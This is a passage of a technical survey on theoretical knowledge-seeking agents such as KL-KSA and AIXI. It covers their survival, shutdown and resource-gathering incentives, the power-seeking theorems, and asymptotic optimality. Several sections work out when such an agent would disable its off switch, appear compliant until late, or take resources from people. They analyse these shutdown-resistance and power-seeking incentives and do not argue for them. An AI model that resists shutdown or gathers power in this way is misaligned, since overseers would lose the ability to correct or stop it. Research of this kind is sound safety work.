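Even for KL-KSA, the expected fall in entropy and the average divergence differ when probability is missing. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an action leaves it only a 1/9 chance of survival, and 10% sure that the action is safe. It expects to survive with probability 0.2, and if it does, it will consider both possibilities equally likely, so its entropy will have risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. By the entropy formula, the action is worth about −0.11 bits, which is worse than certain death. By the average divergence,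 which measures how far the agent's beliefs would move, the action is worth about 0.15 bits. The divergence can never be negative, so it is the safer choice of measure when the agent might die.

The equivalence between missing probability and a permanent state also fails for an agent that values information. Suppose a door is either harmless or deadly, with equal probability, and the agent can open it only now. If death is a state the agent can observe, opening the door always reveals which kind it is, for a gain of 1 bit. If death means no observation, the agent learns something only when it survives, so the expected gain is 0.5 bits.

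This can change what the agent does. Suppose reading gives 0.1 bits per step, and the agent can keep reading if the door turns out to be harmless. An agent with a receding window then opens the door if the window is shorter than 19 steps in the first case, or 9 steps in the second. A reward-seeker would treat both kinds of death the same, but a curious agent has more reason to risk a death that it will observe.

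### Why survivors feel safe

An agent that can die also tends to underestimate the danger it is in. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the same probabilities are rescaled to add up to one so that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a risk, it believes less in the risky environment relative to the safe one. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that.

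For example, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of dying at every step and initially gives equal weight to the true environment and its safe twin. If it survives, its weight on the true environment falls to about 11% after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50, even though its chance of dying at the next step is still 10%.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent's estimate of its probability of death under the universal prior approaches zero along its actual path, even if the true probability does not. Their proof assumes that the true environment is computable. A longer horizon gives the agent more reason to protect itself, but it does not correct this mistake, because the agent comes to see almost no risk of death.

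The agent does not necessarily conclude that it is immortal. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. The agent never jumps, and the risky environment and its twin look identical on the safe path, so surviving there provides no evidence about the cliff. The agent can continue to believe that jumping would kill it.

### Switching the agent off

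Shutdown is a kind of death the agent can predict, so a knowledge-seeker might try to prevent it. In another invented example, an operator will switch the agent off at the end of step 100. As before, reading gives 1 bit per step. The agent can disable the switch before the shutdown, but this takes five steps in which it reads nothing. If it succeeds, it can read forever.

An agent with a fixed lifetime ending at step T learns 100 bits if it allows the shutdown and T − 5 bits if it prevents it. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown only if T is greater than 105. An agent whose lifetime ends at or before step 100 loses no information from the shutdown.

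With a receding window, the agent may ignore the shutdown for most of its life. It can start work on the switch as late as step 96. At that point, it can either read for five more steps, which gives it 5 bits, or spend those steps on the switch and read for the rest of its window, which gives it H − 5 bits. It therefore has a reason to interfere if its window, H, is longer than 10 steps.

For an agent with geometric discounting, the five steps before the shutdown have a share 1 − γ⁵ of the remaining weight, and everything after it has γ⁵. The agent interferes if γ⁵ is more than 1/2, or γ is above about 0.871. This threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of 34 steps.

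An agent with geometric discounting would not disable the switch early, either. It loses five steps of reading whenever it does this, and discounting makes a later loss smaller. With γ = 0.9, the agent's plan at step 1 already includes disabling the switch at step 96, but this adds less than 0.0001 bits to the plan's value. At step 96, disabling the switch adds about 1.8 bits. For its first 95 steps, the agent would therefore behave exactly like one that was going to accept the shutdown. Uncertainty could make it act sooner, for instance if the operator might bring the shutdown forward.

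The result also changes if the agent's only opportunity comes at the start. It would then have to give up its first five steps of reading for books it could read only after step 100. The table compares this case with one where the opportunity comes at the last possible moment.

| Horizon | Disables the switch if it can start at step 96 | Disables the switch if it can start only at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
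| Fixed lifetime ending at step T | if T > 105 | if T > 105 |
| Receding window of H steps | if H > 10 | if H > 105 |
| Geometric | if γ > 0.871 | if γ > 0.978 |
| Weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | yes | no |

The agent with power-law weights declines the opportunity at step 1 because its first five steps carry 83% of its total weight. It would accept if its only opportunity came at step 21 or later. It could therefore pass a test of its attitude to shutdown early on and fail the same test later, without any change to its goal.

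As with the pit, these thresholds assume that the books never run out. If the library contained only 100 bits and there were nothing else to learn, the agent would finish reading just as the operator switched it off, so it would have no reason to disable the switch, whatever its horizon.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose a more direct way to change an agent's attitude to being switched off: give a reward-seeking agent only negative rewards, so that it prefers death to everything else. Once it could destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself until it threatened people. Unlike other tripwires, this one would not need anyone to specify a forbidden condition and check whether the agent had met it.

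A designer could do something similar to KL-KSA by subtracting a fixed amount from its information gain at every step. If that amount were 0.5 bits, an agent that learns 1 bit per step would still want to continue. If it expected to learn only 0.2 bits per step from then on, each step would be worth −0.3 bits, and it would prefer to be switched off. But it would not necessarily wait for the operator to switch it off. Martin and colleagues warn that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a difficult design problem.

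## When gathering resources pays

An agent that disables its off switch gives up five steps of reading so that it can read more later. The same calculation applies to anything that speeds up later learning. A telescope takes time and material to build, but then lets the agent see things it otherwise could not. A far-sighted knowledge-seeker might therefore want instruments, energy and computing power, even if people need them. This claim rests on an informal argument about goals in general. Whether it holds for a particular knowledge-seeker depends on its horizon and how much it has left to learn.

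### Where the claim comes from

Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent tries to survive, but they do not discuss whether it gathers resources. In the 2011 paper and its journal version, Orseau stresses the agent's autonomy and its goal of exploring its entire world. He told MIRI that the 2013 agent is "not a monomaniac agent" because it would probably leave a source of information from time to time to explore elsewhere before coming back. Exploring an entire world may well require vehicles and fuel, but this is an inference from the agent's goal, not a theorem.

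The inference follows an argument known as instrumental convergence. Tarsney (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025) names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as its most prominent advocates. They argue that some things help with a very wide range of goals, so we can expect a rational agent to seek them even if we don't know its ultimate goals. The usual examples are survival, unchanged goals, resources, information and better reasoning. *Institutional AI* (2026) also lists better technology.

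Unlike most agents, a knowledge-seeker wants information for its own sake, so the argument applies only if resources help it learn. They often do. An astronomer, for example, needs a telescope and electricity to run it. But the argument doesn't determine how much time a knowledge-seeker should spend getting resources.

Computing power is a special case because the ideal agent already computes without limit. A faster computer is useful to it only as an object of study. A real machine, however, could use more processors to search further ahead and interpret its observations better, so the claim about computing power applies only to approximations of the ideal agent.

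### A ten-step investment

In a hypothetical example, an agent can gain 1 bit of information per step by reading. It can instead spend ten steps building an instrument, learning nothing during that time, and then gain 3 bits per step.

Suppose first that the information never runs out. With a receding window of H steps, the agent can learn H bits by reading or 3(H − 10) bits by building, so it builds if H is greater than 15. With geometric discounting, reading forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) bits and building is worth 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). The agent therefore builds if γ¹⁰ is greater than 1/3, which means γ must be above about 0.896, an effective horizon of 42 steps.

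An agent with γ = 0.99 values building at 271 bits and reading at 100. But if its planner searched only six steps ahead, construction would take up all six steps and yield no information, so the agent would keep reading.

Now suppose that only 20 bits exist, and that the agent can learn all of them by either reading or building. With a window of 16 steps, it learns 16 bits by reading and 18 by building. With a window of 19 steps, it learns 19 by reading and 20 by building. With a window of 20 steps or more, it learns all 20 either way, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

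With geometric discounting, the agent never builds in the 20-bit world. Building lets it finish after 17 steps instead of 20, but it has to wait ten steps for the first bit, and no value of γ makes the wait worthwhile. Such an agent can benefit from building only if more than 30 bits exist. With 60 bits, it builds if γ is above about 0.911.

| Horizon | Builds if information never runs out | Builds if only 20 bits exist |
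|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | if more than 15 steps remain | if 16 to 19 steps remain |
| Receding window of H steps | if H > 15 | if H is 16 to 19 |
| Geometric | if γ > 0.896 | never |
| Weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | if its age is above 5 | never |

The result changes again if the agent needs the instrument to learn some of the information. Suppose the library holds only 8 of the 20 bits, and the instrument alone can reveal the other 12. Once the agent has read the 8 bits, it can learn nothing more without the instrument. An agent with a window of ten steps or fewer gives no weight to what the instrument would reveal, so it has no reason to build. An agent with geometric discounting builds at any γ above zero. Even with γ = 0.5, the 12 bits have a discounted value of about 0.005 bits, and the library has nothing left to offer.

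A long horizon gives a knowledge-seeking agent a reason to gather resources when there is plenty of information to learn or when it can't reach the information without them. A short effective horizon weakens this incentive, but may not remove it if the agent has already learned everything nearby.

A universal agent always expects to have more to learn, because its prior has infinite entropy, but an instrument won't necessarily keep providing information at a constant rate. The information from tossing a coin of unknown bias grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses, so a machine that tripled the number of tosses would add only about 0.8 bits in total, however long the agent used it. An instrument that only helps the agent answer an old question faster is soon worth little, while one that lets it investigate something new can be worth much more.

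### How much is enough

The number of possible observations also limits how much resources can help the agent. With 16 possible observations, it can expect to gain at most 4 bits per step, whatever equipment it owns. Suppose it already has the instrument that gives 3 bits per step, and could spend another ten steps on raising this to 4. The improvement is worthwhile only if the agent's window is longer than 40 steps, or if γ is above about 0.972. Once it reaches 4 bits per step, no further instrument can make it learn faster, though it might still want resources to reach new places or protect what it has.

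Without such a limit, an agent could keep building forever and never learn anything. If every ten steps of building tripled the rate again, an agent with γ above 0.896 would always prefer another round of building to using the instruments it had. A real machine could add cameras and sensors, so its limit would be much less strict than a universal agent's.

### What the theorems about power prove

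In the best-known attempt to make instrumental convergence precise, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that move between a finite number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and each state has a fixed reward. The researchers define the power of a state s as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get after leaving it, taken over many possible reward functions R:

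POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward available from s under R. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward is there. If the agent can choose between staying and moving permanently to a neighbouring state, the power is 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

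Discounting matters when options last only briefly. If the agent can visit the neighbouring state but has to return one step later, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For a very short-sighted agent, this is close to 2/3, the power it would have if it could stay. For a very patient one, it falls to about 0.58.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the main results. A state that offers a copy of every path another state offers, and perhaps more, has at least as much power under most reward functions. If two actions lead to separate regions, entering the region with more options tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that if one takes any reward function and swaps the rewards between states, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger region as the smaller one.

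For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it chooses. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two room states. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so a sufficiently patient agent enters it.

This tendency appears only if the agent has some patience. With γ = 0, it compares only the next rewards, so the options beyond them make no difference. Reversible choices matter less when the agent is very patient. If it can move between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A very patient agent therefore gains little power by picking up a tool that it could pick up at any time.

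Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Tarsney mentions a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources more directly. The theorem assumes a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how the resources an agent uses at one step produce new ones at the next.

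Turner's theorems do not directly cover information gain either. An optimal agent in this model already knows how its world works, so a knowledge-seeker would have nothing to learn. The model also gives a state the same reward on every visit, whereas opening an envelope yields information only the first time.

Including the agent's beliefs in the state would not fix this, because a universal agent's history grows forever and the number of states would no longer be finite. The swapped rewards would also no longer measure information, since some swaps would assign the largest gain to a state in which the agent is certain of everything and has nothing left to learn.

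*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to any agent that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes and can be redirected towards different outcomes. A knowledge-seeker's utility function is fixed, but changing its beliefs could redirect it. Suppose it can enter a region with one sealed vault or a region with two, and an observer does not know which of the three vaults it is curious about. The observer's better guess is that it will enter the region with two. This suggests that curiosity also favours keeping options open, although a theorem about "most" beliefs would have to specify which sets of beliefs count as "most".

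Tarsney's own results come closer to covering knowledge-seekers. He considers finite decision trees and allows any utility function over their final outcomes. A knowledge-seeker with a finite lifetime fits if each complete history counts as a separate outcome. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true, but that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. We already know a knowledge-seeker's goal, so calculating what an instrument is worth to it is more informative than asking what most agents would do.

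### Empowerment and curiosity

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an agent can seek power out of curiosity, even if power brings it no extra reward. Their argument uses empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the largest mutual information that the agent can create between its next few actions and their results. If each of 100 buttons lights a different lamp, an agent that can press one button has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If nothing responds to the agent's actions, its empowerment is zero.

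The agent they study is Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi compare these predictions, ζ, with the optimal policy, π*. They derive an equation for variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that is easier to compute:

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ)

The sum runs over the next few steps. As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximizes its empowerment.

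The equation supports only the weaker conclusion that the estimate equals the actual empowerment when the divergence reaches zero. The agent need not have moved to a place where the actual empowerment is high. An agent in the locked room could predict its own actions perfectly and still have no control over anything.

Hayashi and Takahashi argue in prose that valuing empowerment leads to seeking power. They imagine an agent choosing between a partly unknown region where it can do many things and a region where it can do and learn less. If both offer the same immediate reward, a pure reward-seeker might be indifferent, while an agent that values empowerment prefers the first. They describe their results as primarily conceptual, and warn that the same concern about power-seeking applies to an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity.

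However, they treat maximizing empowerment as a form of curiosity, and for KL-KSA the two are different. An agent that already knows which lamp each of the 100 buttons lights still has 6.6 bits of empowerment, but it learns nothing by pressing them. Conversely, a window overlooking an unfamiliar city could provide a great deal of information and no control, and KL-KSA would choose the window over the buttons. It seeks control only where control helps it learn, and it would give up control to learn more.

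### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that even if power is useful for most goals, agents will not necessarily pursue it, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

This objection is weaker against a knowledge-seeker, which has only one goal. If taking over a power station increases the information it expects to gain, nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. Harm to other people matters to the agent only if it affects what the agent can learn.

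Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would pursue a goal so single-mindedly. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test more treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, the model refused on moral grounds. This may be somewhat reassuring about language models, which learn from human writing. But KL-KSA could learn just as much about human morality without acting on it, because moral knowledge would change its beliefs but not its goal.

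His criticism of Turner's theorems applies better to knowledge-seekers. Thorstad points out that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that it takes a further argument to show that an agent would take resources from people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A knowledge-seeker could have a similar reason for restraint if it expected to learn more by letting people carry on with their lives, but it might instead expect to learn more by experimenting on them.

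Thorstad further objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting rearranged reward functions. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disapproves of robbing her. Swapping these values would turn him into a robber, but that does not make it likely that he could have become one. The objection applies to using Turner's theorems to predict what a knowledge-seeker will do, but not to the instrument example, which uses the agent's actual utility function.

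To show how much depends on the way one counts states, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by adding more harmless states. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same, then the number of states is also a poor guide to how the agent will treat ordinary shutdown.

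Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the strong claim about disempowerment. He does not prove the claim false, and he leaves open what an agent with a single, known goal would do.

An information-seeking agent would not care how many states Dreamland had. It would lose interest in Dreamland once it understood the sheep, but unread books there might occupy it for a long time. A good enough supply of books would also make other resources less attractive. If the library in the instrument example gave 3 bits per step instead of 1 and never ran out, the agent would have no reason to build the instrument, whatever its horizon.

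## What different horizons cost in learning

A knowledge-seeker may never understand its world, even if it reads, builds instruments or risks its life to learn more. Theorists have therefore asked what each kind of agent would be sure to learn if it lived forever. For reward-seekers, the answer depends on how fast the effective horizon grows with age. For knowledge-seekers, it also depends on whether they carry out their own plans.

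### Optimal in the end

The usual test is asymptotic optimality, which looks at the gap between the agent's value and the best value any agent could achieve from the same position in the true environment. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far does. They divide every value by the total remaining discount weight, because otherwise discounting alone could close the gap.

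For example, an agent that makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps. Its average gap shrinks to zero, so it passes the weak test, but it fails the strong one because the mistakes never stop.

Neither test accounts for how long the agent takes to improve or what it ruins in the meantime. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it has entered a hell it cannot leave, since no other agent could do better from there.

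### What a knowledge-seeker eventually learns

Orseau proved in 2011 that his knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Optimality here is relative to the agent's own utility, not a reward. According to Leike and Hutter, the entropy-seeking agent and KL-KSA are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

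The reasoning is simplest for an agent that measures surprise in bits and uses geometric discounting. Suppose the true world starts with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. Each observation multiplies the probability of the history by the mixture's probability for that observation. No observation can rule out the true world, so the probability of the history never falls below 2⁻⁵⁰. The agent can therefore experience at most 50 bits of surprise in its lifetime.

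Once the agent has used up nearly all of this surprise, it can predict the results of its own plan almost exactly, so it expects to learn almost nothing from that plan. Because it always chooses the plan with the highest expected surprise, it expects to learn no more from any other plan.

If a plan's expected surprise is low, the agent must be almost certain of one result. That result must be the right one, because the true world still has at least its starting weight. Suppose this weight is 1/1,000 and no plan for the next hundred steps has an expected surprise above 0.01 bits. The agent then gives the true result of every hundred-step plan a probability above 99.9%, even if it never carries the plan out.

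This argument requires the agent to follow the plan it values most. The agent that never opens its envelope fails to do this. With a receding window of two or more steps, it always expects 1 bit from its best plan but never gains any information. Orseau's theorem therefore has to exclude some horizon functions, or at least some ways of breaking ties.

The argument also requires a deterministic world, because an entropy-seeking agent can get unlimited surprise from noise. KL-KSA ignores noise, and Orseau and colleagues proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, even in stochastic environments. Leike and Hutter contrast this with an ordinary Bayesian agent, which learns the value of its own policy but generally not the consequences of other actions.

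In a stochastic world, an unlucky run of observations can lower the true environment's weight. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that, with probability 1, the weight does not shrink towards zero. The proof uses the inverse of the weight, whose average stays constant.

The coin lands heads with a probability of either 3/4 or 1/4. If 3/4 is correct, the true environment starts with a weight of 1/2, and the inverse of that weight is 2. Heads raises the weight to 3/4 and makes the inverse 4/3, while tails lowers the weight to 1/4 and makes the inverse 4. The average inverse after the flip is still 3/4 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 4 = 2. A positive quantity whose average stays at 2 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 20, so the weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 5%.

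### Delays and permanent gaps

With geometric discounting, the agent eventually closes every gap in its knowledge that it can still reach, whatever the value of γ, but this can take an extremely long time when the horizon is short.

Suppose an agent is tossing a coin whose bias could be anything. After many tosses, the next one yields about 0.72/n bits, where n is the number of tosses so far. The agent can also walk fifty steps to a box that contains 1 bit, but it can't come back. It should leave when another toss is worth less than the cost of delaying the box by one step:

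0.72/n < (1 − γ) · γ⁵⁰

| Horizon | Tosses before the agent leaves |
|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | about 120 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | about 1,400 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Receding window of 50 steps or fewer | never leaves |

At one toss per second, the agent with γ = 0.5 would leave after about 50 million years. The agent with the receding window never leaves because the box is always beyond its last step. A longer window does not necessarily help. With a window of sixty steps, the agent plans to toss the coin nine more times before leaving, and at the next step it makes the same plan.

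### Why reward-seekers give up

Orseau (2010, 2013) showed that AIXI can fail to learn what it needs to know. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simpler Bayesian agent.

The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky one gives 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and divides the rest among the possible values of i, with later ones less likely. Its discount factor is 0.9.

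At step 0, the risky action has a 1/4 chance of already paying. Trying it once is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent has a reason to explore. But suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. It then assigns probability 102/103 to the action never paying. Even if the action were certain to pay immediately in every other case, another attempt would be worth at most about 0.46, so the agent will never try again. If the risky action starts paying at step 5,000, the agent gets half of what it could have had from then on.

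A longer horizon only postpones this. In the same example, an agent with γ = 0.999 permanently stops exploring if the risky action fails at step 1,000 or later. A knowledge-seeker would keep trying the risky action, because the safe one gives the same reward in every possible world and so provides no information.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) points out that Bayesian agents such as *AIXI* can fail even with a finite class of deterministic environments. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a lever always gives a reward of 1, and a 99% chance that it never gives any. With γ = 0.9 and a safe alternative that always gives 1/2, trying the lever is worth about 0.46, so the agent never tries it. The paper proposes an agent that is optimistic about its environment, and proves that it eventually acts optimally at every step if the class is finite. An optimistic agent would try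 the lever because it might give a reward, and would learn after one step whether it does.

### Which horizons leave time to explore

Universal agents consider infinitely many environments, which makes optimal behavior harder to guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

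The proof uses a world in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches, because each such stretch would reduce its value by a fixed amount. Let T be the step after which it never again chooses "down" for that long. A second world is identical until T, but after that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". With γ = 0.99, the run has to last 29 steps. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so it never unlocks the reward, and its value in the second world stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

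Weak optimality allows occasional long experiments, but only if the horizon does not grow too fast. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), Lattimore and Hutter proved that even weak optimality is impossible. In their counterexample, an agent must choose "down" from some step t until step 2t to unlock the higher reward. At age 1,000, this takes another 1,000 steps. An agent that kept making such experiments in a world without the higher reward would spend too much of its life on them for its average performance to approach the optimum, but one that stopped could miss a reward that matters within its horizon.

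With geometric discounting, the useful experiments have a fixed length, so an agent can spread them further apart over time. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent that does this. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts as if it were in the first one consistent with its history. At step t, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t, choosing its actions at random for log t steps.

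This is enough in the limit, but very slow. If the logarithm is natural, the bursts reach 29 steps only after about 4 trillion steps. A burst of 29 random choices then has about a 1 in 537 million chance of being all "down". The theorem guarantees success only because the agent can make infinitely many attempts.

### Exploring when there is something to learn

A more selective agent explores only when it expects to learn something. Lattimore's BayesExp, as Leike and Hutter describe it, combines a reward-seeker with KL-KSA. At each step, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold εₜ, it acts as a knowledge-seeker for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as a reward-seeker and checks again. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the agent ages.

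BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all stochastic computable environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. According to Leike and Hutter, Lattimore proved that this condition is also necessary. Geometric discounting meets it, but power-law discounting does not.

The condition is sufficient because the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 starts with 100 bits of uncertainty and has a threshold of 0.01 bits at step 100 million. Each burst of exploration so far had an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits, so the agent should expect no more than 10,000 bursts. If each lasts at most 459 steps, together they take up at most 4.6 million steps, or less than 5% of its life. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), by contrast, a single burst at age 1,000 would last 99,000 steps.

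The Thompson sampling agent is also weakly optimal and does not calculate information gain. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment during one interval, and then picks again. The true environment keeps some weight, so the agent picks it infinitely often. If the reward expected under another environment is too high, the agent discovers this when it acts optimally for that environment.

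Taking random actions less and less often does not ensure enough exploration. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t. Its chances of exploring while the door is open add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so on average it tries the door only once in an infinite lifetime. If it has not tried the door by step 1,000, the chance that it ever will is about 0.2%. Cohen and colleagues make the same objection to random exploration, and note that an exploration rate that declines more slowly would still miss rarer events.

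### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. The proof requires a bounded horizon.

Inq normally maximizes its expected reward, but it sometimes takes a step of an expedition, which is a plan of m steps that maximizes expected information gain. It considers expeditions of every length, including ones that would have begun a few steps ago. The probability of following a particular expedition for one step is

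min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain}

where η is a constant that sets how strongly the agent responds to information. The limit on the left ensures that all the probabilities add up to at most 1. A one-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/2, and a ten-step expedition at most 1/1,100.

Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, which keeps its expected loss small even partway through one. If it committed to long expeditions instead, its value would drop sharply each time it set out, and it would fail the strong test.

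This also explains how Inq avoids the impossibility result. Lattimore and Hutter's proof constructs the second world around the step T, after which a deterministic agent never runs another long experiment. A random policy has no such fixed step. Its probability of exploring can approach zero while it still explores infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore about seven times on average between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000.

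The proof for Inq assumes a prior with finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. As the agent learns, the expected information gain from expeditions of any given length approaches zero, and so does its total probability of exploring. When even the most informative plans of a given length would yield little new information, the agent can predict the result of every plan of that length. With a bounded horizon, some fixed length covers nearly everything the agent cares about, so its choices become nearly optimal.

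If the horizon kept growing, Inq might learn to predict the next hundred steps, then the next thousand, but never as far ahead as its horizon. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would then no longer be strongly optimal. They suspect more tentatively that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They have proved neither claim.

The guarantee gives little information about how fast Inq learns. Inq may have to choose a ten-step expedition ten times in a row to complete it. If no other rule recommended the same actions, the probability of this would be at most about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The probability is higher if different expeditions involve the same actions or if the reward-seeking action is also informative.

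| Agent | Horizon | Environments | Proved optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau's knowledge-seeker | certain horizon functions | deterministic | strong, for its own utility |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | geometric | deterministic | weak, for rewards |
| BayesExp | grows more slowly than age | stochastic | weak, for rewards |
| Inq | bounded | stochastic | strong, for rewards |

Cohen and colleagues tested Inq in mazes of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 tiles, each with one reward dispenser. They set η to 1 and took the payout rate, discount factor, number of runs and six-step search from the maze experiments of Aslanides, Leike and Hutter. Inq did about as well as BayesExp in both mazes. It also did about as well as the Thompson sampling agent in the small maze, but outperformed it in the large one.

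Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the short search. When the Thompson sampling agent picked a world in which the dispenser was more than six steps away, its planner found no reward and the agent moved at random. Inq and BayesExp still had an incentive to visit the nearest unexplored tiles. The experiment supports using information gain to guide exploration, but it does not test the long expeditions that Inq's guarantee depends on, because the search depth limited them all to six steps.

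### Learning does not lengthen the search

An agent that always searches k steps ahead may never behave like one that plans over an infinite future, however much it learns. Suppose a lever gives no reward for the first k pulls in a row and a reward of 1 for every pull after that, while a button always gives 0.1. Even if the agent knows exactly how both work, it finds no reward from the lever within k steps, so it presses the button forever.

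With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, an infinite-horizon planner would value the lever at about 0.90 of the highest possible value, and the button at 0.10. The k-step planner permanently loses this difference of 0.80. Increasing k to 20 would solve the problem for this lever, but not for one that requires twenty unrewarded pulls.

Predicting its own later behaviour might not help the agent either. Suppose it searches k steps ahead and assumes it will then return to its usual habits. If it has always pressed the button, it expects to stop pulling the lever just before the lever first yields information, so it never starts. Its prediction is then correct, and nothing it observes gives it a reason to change.

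### What a computer could approximate

Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the same program to predict the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The agent gets no reward, although it could have had the maximum at every step. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification of this argument shows that no computable random policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

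Lattimore and Hutter do not consider this a serious obstacle in practice, because the world is usually not designed to defeat a particular agent. It could matter if the environment contains other learning agents, since each might try to become complex enough to outwit the others.

A program can still approach some of these ideals. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of answers that converges on the correct value. The program can be stopped at any time, but in general nobody can tell how close its current answer is. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any computable finite lifetime, both kinds of knowledge-seeker have limit-computable policies whose value is within any chosen margin of the best possible.

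Because the agent's lifetime is finite, it has only finitely many possible histories, and a program can approximate the contribution of each one. Finding an exactly optimal action is harder, because two actions may have equal values, and a program that keeps improving its estimates might switch between them forever. The upper bound for exact optimality therefore allows the program to consult an oracle for the halting problem, which no computer can solve. Leike and Hutter suspect that this bound, which they established, cannot be improved, but they have not proved it.

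They also do not expect BayesExp itself to be limit computable, but they constructed a limit-computable version that uses nearly optimal policies for seeking rewards and knowledge. They proved that this version remains weakly optimal if Hₜ(εₜ)/(t · εₜ) approaches zero, where Hₜ(εₜ) is the effective horizon with a cutoff of εₜ. This ratio is the limit on total exploration from the 100-bit example, without the constant 100.

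### The price of trying everything

An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal may not survive. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a strongly optimal agent's value does not approach the maximum (the environment has no "heaven"), then with probability 1 any given event will either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

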